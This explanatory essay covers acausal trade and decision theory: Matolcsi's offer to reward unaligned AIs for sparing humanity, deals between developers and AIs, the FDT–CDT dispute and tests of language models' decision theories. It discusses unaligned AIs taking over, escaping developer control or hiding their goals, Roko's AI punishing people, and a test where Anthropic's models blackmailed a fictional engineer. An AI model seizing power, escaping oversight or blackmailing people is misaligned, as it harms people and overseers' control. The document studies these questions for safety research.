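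A paperclip maximizer is a stock example of an AI that wants only as many paperclips as possible. By sparing Earth, it loses the use of one planet if it is in the real world and gains 10 if it is in one of these simulations. Sparing Earth is the better choice if the AI assigns a probability above 1/11, or about 9%, to being in such a simulation.

The reward matters because Nelson's version includes a punishment, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that an AI that follows logical decision theory would refuse to give in to such a threat. Matolcsi agrees, mainly for moral reasons, that people shouldn't threaten AIs, and wants every simulated AI to end up glad that it was created.

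Matolcsi would demand more from an AI that wanted only to survive or to finish a limited task. It would have to hand power to a successor that had human values and would protect it. In a simulation, an AI that did this would be sure to survive. One that only spared humanity would have a 50% chance, and one that harmed people unnecessarily would have at most a 25% chance. This is closer to a threat, although the simulated AI would not have existed without the people making the offer. Matolcsi admits that such an AI might prefer to conquer the universe and run its own simulations, in which every copy of its younger self survives. Nelson had listed a similar possibility among the ways his plan could fail.

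The word "bamboozle" in Matolcsi's title is misleading, as he says himself, because people in successful worlds really give up planets to rescue people in unsuccessful ones. Someone who values all planets equally would reject a deal that gives up 10 to save one. Matolcsi accepts it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed.

### What sparing humanity costs the AI

An AI that follows updateless decision theory would judge the offer as it looked in advance. Let *a* be the chance that people succeed and *R* the number of planets they then pay for each planet spared. Sparing Earth is worthwhile for the AI if:

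*a* × *R* > 1 − *a*

If people have a 10% chance of success, they must offer more than 9 planets, so Matolcsi's 10 are just enough.

Sparing Earth could deprive the AI of more than one planet's resources, however, because turning the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, which would kill everyone on it, could be the fastest way to start expanding. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach, about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Allowing for aliens who might take territory first, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in 100 million. He thinks enough people would want to save their friends and families to raise one part in ten million for payments. The AI might also build its factories on Mars, or need the time anyway to make sure its probes stay under its control.

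The table applies the formula to both costs.

| Chance that people succeed | Payment for one planet | Payment for a year's delay, as a share of the reachable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 planet | 1 in 100 million |
| 10% | 9 planets | 9 in 100 million |
| 1% | 99 planets | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | about a billion planets | about 10 times the whole |

Even with a chance of one in a billion, the successful civilization could easily give up the planets, because the reachable universe contains billions of galaxies. But it could not compensate the AI for a year's delay even by giving up everything. The plan can therefore work under very pessimistic estimates of *a* if the AI loses only a planet, but not if it loses a year.

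### Who can pay

Soares had argued against hoping that a sophisticated decision theory would make a superintelligence generous, since a paperclip maximizer trades only if it expects more paperclips as a result. He also rejected schemes in which the AI gives people half the universe and they use part of it to reward simulated copies of the AI. The AI would do better to keep everything, since people could not give back more than they had received. Matolcsi agrees with both points, but in his proposal the people rewarding the AI have their own resources, because they live in worlds where people succeeded in aligning AI.

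The two then argued over how many such worlds there are. Someone may give humanity a 20% chance of success only because they don't know how hard it is to align an AI. People might then succeed in nearly all branches of the many-worlds interpretation if the problem is easy, or in hardly any if it is hard, rather than in 20% of them. Soares said that if success would have taken 75 coincidences, each with even odds, the survivors would struggle to buy the losers even one star with everything they had. The chance of 75 such coincidences is 2^−75, or about one in 4 × 10^22.

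Matolcsi answered that the payers could come from a history that separated from ours 200 years ago. Soares objected that an earlier separation allows more survivors but also leaves them more lost populations to rescue. He thought payers from a history that separated recently would include the same people and have a reason to care about us, but few of them would survive. Matolcsi replied that only the ratio of saved worlds to lost ones matters.

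He also applied the argument to Soares's own career. Tiny physical events determined that Soares was born rather than a sibling. If such events over several decades could not change the chance of success by more than 2^−75, neither could Soares's work, and Soares would do more good by buying malaria nets. Soares agreed that 75 coincidences spread over 50 years would very likely be enough. He had meant the figure for people who wait until self-replicating factories are already advancing on them. His best guess in 2024 was still that a doomed Earth would need more than 75 coincidences from then on, though he had not thought about it in detail.

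Matolcsi's argument is good evidence against the extreme figure over decades, but it doesn't show that survivors are common. He conceded that a chance of one in a billion would make it hard to compensate for a year's delay, as the table shows.

### How the payers identify the right AI

Unaligned AIs could want many different things, and the survivors don't know which one killed the people they hope to save. Soares gave the example that some AIs might make paperclips and others giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi replied that the survivors don't have to know, because they can simulate a broad sample of the AIs that people might have built and reward each one with whatever it values. A real AI that wants obelisks will then spare humanity if it can't rule out being part of the sample.

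Suppose half of all civilizations align their AI, and each of those civilizations runs two simulations in which an unaligned AI takes over. Then for every real AI that takes over, there are two simulated ones. Matolcsi says an AI that knows only this should assign a probability of 2/3 to being simulated.

Soares objected that many more histories look plausible than actually happen, so the simulators will waste most of their effort on AIs that no real history produces. If real histories produce a thousand kinds of AI and the simulators spread their simulations evenly over a million kinds, they will simulate each real kind a thousand times less often than if they had simulated only the real kinds. An AI that knows it is one of the real kinds would then face odds of 500 to 1 against being simulated, instead of 2 to 1 in favour, and ten planets would no longer be enough to persuade it to spare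 humanity.

This works only if the AI can tell which kinds are real. Matolcsi saw no reason a young AI would know more about this than a civilization with superintelligent advisers. Soares thought the AI wouldn't have to work it out, because being part of an orderly physical history is a simpler explanation than being in a simulation within one. Neither persuaded the other, and they offered to bet $100 on whose side a panel of judges would take.

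Matolcsi seems right about an AI that has only just taken over. It has seen only one world, and if that world is a simulation, the simulators designed it to look real. A much more advanced AI might find evidence that the simulators had overlooked, which is why Matolcsi wants the AI to commit itself early.

### Competing offers

The unaligned AI could use simulations too. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that an AI that had taken over the universe could simulate its own younger self, so that the younger AI would think it was probably in one of those simulations. If AIs win much more often than people, they can run far more simulations.

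But these simulations do not cancel the offer by themselves. If a simulation never rewards the AI inside it, that AI gains nothing by harming the simulated people, so it can still base its decision on the other possibilities. To change that decision, the victorious AI would have to reward copies that refused the offer. Matolcsi doubts that it would offer more than humanity would, because some people would give up many planets to save Earth, and an AI that values every planet equally would not give up more than one planet to gain one.

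Soares also expected other competition. Other unaligned AIs might offer to make paperclips in exchange for something they want. Friendly aliens might buy records of human brains from the AI that killed everyone, and he thought people were more likely to survive this way than through payments from a more successful version of humanity. He did not consider either possibility a good reason to stop warning people that AI could kill them.

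### Roko's AI and the paperclip maximizer

In another online discussion, someone suggested that Roko's AI could bargain with unaligned AIs instead of frightening donors. It would simulate many of them and give those that spared humans some of what they wanted. The proposer thought people had an ordinary causal reason to build such an AI, since the more likely it was to exist, the more it could offer, but worried that it might not have enough of the universe to share if too many AIs accepted.

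The proposer described the paperclip maximizer's reasoning as acausal, and suspected that a follower of causal decision theory would care only about rewards inside the simulation. A commenter disagreed, arguing that Roko's AI would make real paperclips in return, and that a simulated maximizer wants those as much as a real one does. The maximizer must believe that an AI that reasons acausally probably exists, but it need not reason acausally itself. To the commenter, only the decision to set up the simulations seemed to require an acausal theory.

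A paperclip maximizer that follows CDT would still accept Matolcsi's offer if it thought it had more than a 1/11 chance of being simulated. But a civilization that has aligned its AI and follows CDT has no reason to give the promised reward, since nothing it does can affect an AI in a world where people failed. An AI that understood this would not expect a reward. The offer therefore depends on the civilization reasoning acausally, unless it committed itself before it knew the outcome or simply wants to keep its word.

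The AI's decision theory also determines whether the number of simulations matters. Habryka, another commenter on Matolcsi's post, thought that running many simulations was a distraction and expected ordinary acausal trade to work without them. For an updateless AI, one simulation that gives it 10 million planets is as good as a million that give it 10 each. Matolcsi agreed, but thought the first AI to take over might well follow something like CDT. Such an AI would respond to its chance of being simulated, and more simulations could raise that chance.

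### Keeping the promise after success

A civilization that has survived has nothing left to fear from the AI, but to keep the promise, the civilization would have to give up planets to help people in worlds it cannot reach, perhaps a million years after someone made the promise. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), Nelson's revised list of problems, calls the risk that it won't a "credibility gap". People might lose the desire to keep their word, or find an easy and useless way to satisfy a vague promise. The second danger applies particularly to the Open Promise.

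Matolcsi wanted to commit himself now because he feared that his future self, once safe, would find better uses for the planets. Wei Dai replied that nothing people do today can bind them so far in the future. He compared such a commitment to a child's promise to spend all the money he ever earns on comic books and action figures, which he ignores as an adult. Matolcsi thought an adult probably would keep a solemn childhood promise to spend one hundred-millionth of his fortune on action figures. Wei Dai answered that people today benefit less from each additional dollar, but future utilitarians might have a good use for every planet.

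A commenter called Buck advised promising to think carefully about the plan later instead of committing to it. He thought acausal trade could be dangerous and an early commitment might be a mistake.

Another commenter thought the AI would still accept if it saw a 50% chance that the promise would be kept. Whether the AI should accept depends on the size of the offer. If only a fraction *h* of successful civilizations keep the promise, the condition for accepting becomes *a* × *h* × *R* > 1 − *a*. With *a* at 10% and *h* at 50%, people would have to offer more than 18 planets instead of 9, so an offer of 10 would be too small.

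A written promise can influence a future AI causally, because the AI can read it whether or not it is in a simulation. Matolcsi says he published his post mainly to give a future AI evidence that people like him would keep their promises. But the post is good evidence only if people who write such things tend to follow through, which nobody can observe yet.

### Promises to AI systems before they become superintelligent

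People can also make promises to AI systems in their own world and keep them a few years later. In such a deal, an AI might reveal that its goals differ from its developers', or stop trying to escape their control, in return for something it wants. In *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, the law professor Peter Salib argues that an agent with no way to cooperate has only uncooperative ways to get what it wants. The article describes a particular opportunity for deals with an AI that is capable enough to try to seize power but could not be sure of succeeding.

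Suppose that a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI and a failed one is worth nothing. Let *w* be its chance of success, *D* the value of what people offer, and *h* the probability that they will pay. The AI should accept if:

*h* × *D* > 100 × *w*

Suppose an unaligned AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If its chance of success is 20%, it should accept an offer worth 40 if it thinks people are more than 50% likely to keep their promise. If its chance is 99%, the offer would have to be worth more than 99, even if the AI trusted people completely. Deals are therefore most useful before an AI becomes superintelligent. They are also easier to make with an AI that wants something limited, such as to keep running, because people can offer it nearly everything it wants.

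Every step of such a deal can be causal. The AI reads the offer and reveals its goals, which gives its developers information they can use. The developers then have what they wanted, so, like Roko's AI, they need another reason to follow through.

Unlike Roko's AI, the developers may have to deal with other AIs later. Suppose that they would give up 5 units of value by keeping their promise, and that a later AI's cooperation would be worth 20 to them. If that AI is 60% likely to cooperate with developers who keep their promises and 10% likely to cooperate with developers who cheat, keeping the promise gains them 0.5 × 20 = 10 in expectation. That is more than the 5 they give up, so developers who follow CDT would keep it. They would not have this reason if they expected never to need another deal, for instance because the next AI will be fully aligned.

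A promise that must last until then needs some other support. The developers could give the payment to independent trustees in advance, much as builders can commit an AI to a threat by designing it to punish. A law could let someone sue on the AI's behalf. Neither measure would help unless the AI could learn of it, and developers control almost everything an AI reads. They also test models with invented situations, such as one in which Anthropic's models blackmailed a fictional engineer, so a model may reasonably take a genuine offer for another test.

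Developers could make a genuine offer easier to recognize by publishing its terms well in advance, so that outside organizations discuss them and the discussion enters later training data. They could also reserve certain wording for real offers and never use it in tests. Keeping small promises to today's models would give later models a record for judging whether to trust an offer.

People also need some assurance that the AI will keep its side of the deal. Soares imagined a guard who considers releasing a paperclip maximizer in exchange for half the universe. The guard thinks there is a 50% chance that it will keep the bargain, so they expect to get a quarter of the universe on average and let it out. But an AI that intended to cheat would have looked the same to the guard, so the maximizer loses nothing by cheating. A deal avoids this problem if the AI acts first and people can check what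 it has done. For example, the AI could point out a hidden flaw in its own training that engineers can confirm.

The AI also has to exist when its reward is due. Anthropic has committed to storing the weights of its models (their trained parameters) indefinitely, which would allow it to restart an old model and give it what it was promised. The commitment does not depend on a model's cooperation, so it is not itself a deal, but breaking it would give later models reason to doubt the company's other promises.

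## Whether a superintelligence would reason acausally

Roko's AI has to reason acausally to follow through on its threat, and so does a distant superintelligence that runs copies of an Earth-based AI. If such agents followed causal decision theory (CDT), they would see no point in following through. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the evidence consists of arguments about which decision theory one would adopt and tests of much weaker AIs.

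### Why a follower of CDT might change itself

An AI that can rewrite its own code can change how it makes decisions, and it may have reason to do so even if it follows causal decision theory (CDT). In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) imagine offering a follower of CDT a binding commitment to take one box in Newcomb's problem, before the predictor makes her forecast. The agent accepts because the commitment causes the predictor to expect it to take one box, which makes it much more likely to get the million dollars. An AI could make the same commitment by rewriting itself.

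A commenter in the LessWrong thread on acausal extortion pointed out that a follower of causal decision theory has reason to become an agent that makes acausal deals, but only deals that start after the change. The person who asked the thread's question called the result a "Past Causal Future Timeless Decision Theory" agent.

Suppose an AI faces Newcomb's problem twice, with the usual sums and two predictors who are right 99% of the time. The first predictor studies the AI on Monday and fills her boxes. The AI can rewrite itself on Tuesday. The second predictor studies it on Wednesday, and on Thursday it opens both sets of boxes. Let *p* be the probability that the first opaque box already holds the million. On Tuesday, a follower of CDT values its options as follows:

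| What the AI will do on Thursday | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes each time | $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take one box each time | $1,000,000 × *p* | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes first, then one box | $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 | $990,000 |

The last option is best whatever *p* is, so the AI becomes an agent that takes one box if the forecast came after Tuesday and both boxes if it came before.

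If the first predictor foresaw all this, she probably left her opaque box empty. The AI then gets $11,000 on average from the first problem and $990,000 from the second, or $1,001,000 in total. An AI that had followed a logical decision theory since before Monday would get $1,980,000, and one that never changed would get $22,000. The AI can work this out on Tuesday, but taking one box in the first problem would still cost it $1,000, because nothing it does on Tuesday can affect what happened on Monday.

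### People who decided before the AI existed

People who refused to help before the AI existed are like Monday's predictor. With the earlier figures for Roko's AI, a policy of punishing gains 10 units if a donor foresees it and responds, and each punishment loses 1. An AI that rewrites itself after the donor has refused cannot gain the 10 units, so CDT gives it no reason to become one that punishes that donor. It might become an AI that carries out threats against people who are still deciding, since they can see what it has become. But that would be an ordinary causal threat, and preventing the AI from being built would prevent the threat.

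The date of a prediction matters less than whether the AI can affect it by rewriting itself. Suppose that, a thousand years after the AI's rewrite, a distant civilization works out from physics alone how AIs on planets like Earth behave. If no signal from Earth ever reaches the civilization, the rewrite has no effect on its forecast, so the AI would treat the forecast like one made before the rewrite. Similarly, however thoroughly a distant superintelligence that began with CDT rewrites itself, it has no reason to run copies of an AI on Earth that can never observe it.

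Promises are easier to extend in this way. People who commit themselves before anyone knows whether alignment will succeed, as Nelson wanted Alice to do before the coin toss, can still influence what an AI reads if alignment fails.

### An AI that starts with another theory

This limit applies only to an AI that begins with CDT. The asker replied that an AI might already have learned timeless decision theory by the time it became superintelligent, and would then have no reason to go back to CDT. The commenter objected that learning about a theory doesn't mean adopting it. They agreed that an AI could reason this way, approve of its own reasoning and be highly effective, but doubted that one would do so unless someone designed it to.

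Both positions are consistent with the example. An AI that already follows a logical decision theory on Tuesday would count a switch to CDT as a loss, because it treats Monday's forecast as depending on the same decision procedure it uses. An AI that follows CDT would change only how it handles later forecasts. Each AI approves of roughly the theory it started with, so the ability to rewrite itself doesn't lead every AI to the same theory.

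The asker also suggested that a superintelligence that follows CDT might notice that it could exist in a larger share of possible worlds if it switched to acausal reasoning. This argument is circular. A follower of CDT can care about every branch of the many-worlds interpretation, but it still judges its acts by what they cause in those branches, and punishing a donor after the fact doesn't cause the AI's creation in any of them.

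Competition might favour logical decision theories, since their followers do well against opponents who can predict them. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulates direct competition between followers of functional decision theory (FDT), one of the logical theories, and followers of CDT and evidential decision theory (EDT). But an AI of the kind that emerges on Tuesday would do just as well against opponents who predict it only after the change. The asker wondered what process could select for that kind of AI without also selecting for the timeless kind. Perhaps none could, but such a process wouldn't select against the Tuesday kind either, and only the timeless kind would have a reason to punish people for what they did before it existed.

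In *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld thinks it plausible that AIs will reason acausally. Acausal reasoning may matter more to AIs than to other agents because an AI's source code can be read and copied. But he notes that supporters of acausal theories have not settled on a formal version that anyone could build into an AI.

Oesterheld considers how people might cooperate with AIs elsewhere in the universe, helping an AI because similar reasoning would lead it to help them. He warns that human decisions may correlate much less with those of AIs than with those of other evolved minds. A superintelligence might also know in such detail how people behave that it would not need to cooperate to make their cooperation more likely. He answers that it will probably think about acausal cooperation before it knows that much, and should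 commit to cooperating then.

A weak correlation would be a more serious problem for Roko's threat, which requires people's expectations to vary with what the AI will actually do. Committing early wouldn't help, because an AI can commit before it studies the records but not before the people in them made their choices.

### The dispute over functional decision theory

An AI that chose its decision theory by reflection might be swayed by philosophers' arguments about decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT using a prisoner's dilemma between twins who reason in exactly the same way but can't communicate. Twins who follow CDT both defect, while twins who follow FDT both cooperate because they see that their choices must match, just as two calculators working on the same sum must give the same answer.

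EDT also recommends cooperation here. To separate EDT from FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares use a case like the earlier one of the gene and the harmless food, but with smoking instead of eating. FDT permits smoking, while a simple reading of EDT advises against it. They argue that followers of FDT do better on average across such problems than followers of either rival theory.

Defenders of CDT answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Anyone can invent a predictor who rewards people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but that wouldn't make alphabetical order a good way to make decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such a predictor rewards a particular method of deciding, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice itself, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

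*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticizes many decision theorists for holding strong opinions about Newcomb's problem without specifying an objective measure of performance. The right choice does seem to depend on the measure. People who take one box leave with more money on average, but given what the boxes already held, each of them would have left with $1,000 more by taking both.

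In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill criticized FDT for turning down guaranteed gains. In his example, a person must choose between two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but a predictor who errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions has put a bomb in it if she expected the person to choose the right-hand one. She has left a note saying that she expected "right" and so put the bomb in the left-hand box. FDT still recommends taking the left-hand box, even though the person will burn to death.

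The recommendation looks better before anyone reads the note. If death counts as a loss of $1 billion, a policy of choosing the left-hand box has an expected loss of 10^9 × 10^−24 = 10^−15 dollars, compared with $100 for choosing the right-hand box. But the person reading the note already knows that the policy has gone wrong.

Soares denies that followers of logical decision theory give up guaranteed gains. He discusses a hitchhiker stranded in a desert, whom a driver rescues only if she predicts that he will pay her $10,000 when they reach the city. MacAskill would say that once the hitchhiker is in the city, he can keep the money for certain. Soares argues that this can't happen if the driver predicts accurately, because people who wouldn't pay never reach the city. He proposes splitting each problem into the case where the predictor was right and the case where she was wrong, and weighing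 the two.

Roko's AI is in much the same position as the person reading the note, since it can see from its records that its threat has failed. If we split its problem as Soares suggests, punishing gains 10 units if the donor's forecast depended on the AI's decision, but loses 1 unit in every case. Punishing is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of that dependence is above 0.1. The predictor in MacAskill's example is almost never wrong, but when a person guesses what a future AI will do, the probability that the guess depends on the AI's decision might be far below 0.1. An AI could therefore accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about FDT and still decide not to punish the donor.

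Wolfgang Schwarz had criticized FDT the year before, using an example even closer to Roko's AI. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. His father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably never have been born, so under FDT he should have them. Schwarz finds this absurd, because the man already exists. A defender can reply that men with the opposite policy are mostly never born, but that does little to help a man who has already been born.

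MacAskill also argued that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems are computing the same function. If a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one, it might be computing different answers, or its makers might use the sign in the opposite way. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the dependence between an agent and an imperfect model of it to be a matter of degree. But FDT needs a way to measure that degree, and it is unclear how to do this when the model is a frightened person's rough idea of a future AI.

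Philosophers remain divided on Newcomb's problem. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a LessWrong post, reports that about 39% of professional philosophers chose both boxes in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, more than chose any other answer. In another PhilPapers survey, about 31% favoured both boxes, 21% one box, and 47% gave some other answer. Outside philosophy, people split roughly evenly. We can learn little about support for FDT from these figures, since followers of EDT also take one box. But they suggest that intelligent people can think about the problem for a long time without agreeing, so it would be rash to assume that all superintelligences would agree.

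### Tests of language models

Researchers can at least study which answers training produces in existing AIs. In 2024 Oesterheld and others published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision is evidence about what copies or predictors of it do. They found that models that reasoned better about these problems, and that did better on general tests, were more likely to favour taking one box.

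Epoch AI describes the current version, DTBench, as 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have a correct answer, such as what CDT recommends in a given case, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 measure attitudes, such as whether a model would recommend taking one box. Anthropic says a second expert, Emery Cooper, independently checked the 407 questions.

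Anthropic found the pattern from 2024 again when testing Claude Opus 4.7, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also includes an evaluation of decision theory. The team behind DTBench later found that the correlation between reasoning well and preferring EDT's answers to CDT's was 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. The team doesn't know why. One suggestion is that Anthropic trains its models on more text influenced by LessWrong, where theories that recommend taking one box are popular.

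A preference for EDT wouldn't usually be enough to make an AI carry out Roko's threat once it had read that a donor refused. The AI would also have to be updateless, and DTBench contains few questions that test for this. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's report on that model, members of the DTBench team said that EDT and FDT agree on almost all their questions. They tentatively plan to add more questions that test updatelessness separately.

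Cooper reviewed the 17 attitude questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT, setting aside 16 more that also measured something else. On 13 of the 17, FDT and EDT give the same answer, so the model departed from both. Only two depended on whether an agent should be updateless. In one of the questions Cooper set aside, an AI assistant notices that a program will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT recommends than as EDT recommends. The question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. DTBench counts this as the CDT answer, but it could just reflect a view about an assistant's duties.

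When asked directly to name a decision theory, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT all 100 times. FDT is closer to the reasoning Roko's AI would need, though a model can name a theory without following it.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, studied models' choices instead of their opinions by having nine models play a prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often arguing that it couldn't control the other player's decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the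 time at 80% similarity, but never at higher levels.

The models' written reasoning suggests that many cooperated for acausal reasons. They usually tried to maximize their own score and argued that a similar player would make the same choice. But Kundu and colleagues also told five of the models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how anyone plays. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognized that the similarity score was meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%.

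An AI that made this mistake, too readily assuming that its decisions were linked to people's decisions, might punish refusals because it wrongly believed that people's expectations had depended on its choice. The victims would suffer even though the threat gained the AI nothing.

### Why these answers are weak evidence

A model can give opposite answers when the wording changes. In one test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes at first, then took one when the prompt told it to ignore what philosophers think. The first answer may therefore reflect deference to experts, and the second an attempt to please the person asking.

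*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal test of seven models in early 2026. All seven took one box in the standard problem. When the prize in the opaque box fell from $1,000,000 to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is then worth about $991 on average and taking both is worth about $1,010, so EDT and FDT also recommend taking both. Taking one box remains better only if the predictor is more than 99.95% accurate. Grok did the same calculation as DeepSeek but still took one box, so it may have been following a slogan about one-boxing more than any decision theory.

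Further training can also change a model's answers. After reinforcement learning in games like the twin prisoner's dilemma, 24 of Kimi K2.6's answers to the attitude questions switched from favoring EDT to favoring CDT, and only 2 switched the other way, an imbalance very unlikely to be due to chance. Developers may therefore change an AI's decision theory without meaning to, and nobody knows what training a superintelligence would have.

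None of these tests lets a model harm someone, at a real loss to itself, for a choice that person made before the model existed. A closer test would hold the loss fixed and vary whether the person could have predicted the model. A model that reasoned like Roko's AI would punish only people who could have predicted it, while a vengeful model would also punish people who couldn't have.

### Acausal reasoning without threats

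An AI that reasons acausally may have no use for threats. Yudkowsky and Soares count resistance to extortion among the advantages of functional decision theory (FDT). If an AI expects its targets to reason as it does, it should expect them to refuse. Threats work better against people who consider each threat separately and give in. For the threat to work, however, these people must also be able to predict what the AI will do, and people who know that much about an AI are likely to understand the case for refusing.

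Schwarz also rejects FDT's advice about blackmail. He argues that someone who is already being blackmailed may do better to pay a small sum than to be ruined for the sake of a policy that has failed to deter the blackmailer. If he is right and a superintelligence agrees with him, it would give in more easily to other agents' threats. But by the same reasoning, it wouldn't punish people for the sake of a policy that had already failed.

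An AI that wants to influence people before it exists can promise rewards instead of threatening punishment, though it would also need acausal reasoning to deliver them. In the first example of a threat, 30% of people helped, and the AI lost 5 for each person it punished, or 3.5 per person overall. If a promise works equally well and the AI also loses 5 for each reward, it loses only 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 per person. The threat results in a smaller loss only if more than half of people comply. Unlike the promise, it also gives people who don't comply a reason to stop the AI from being built.
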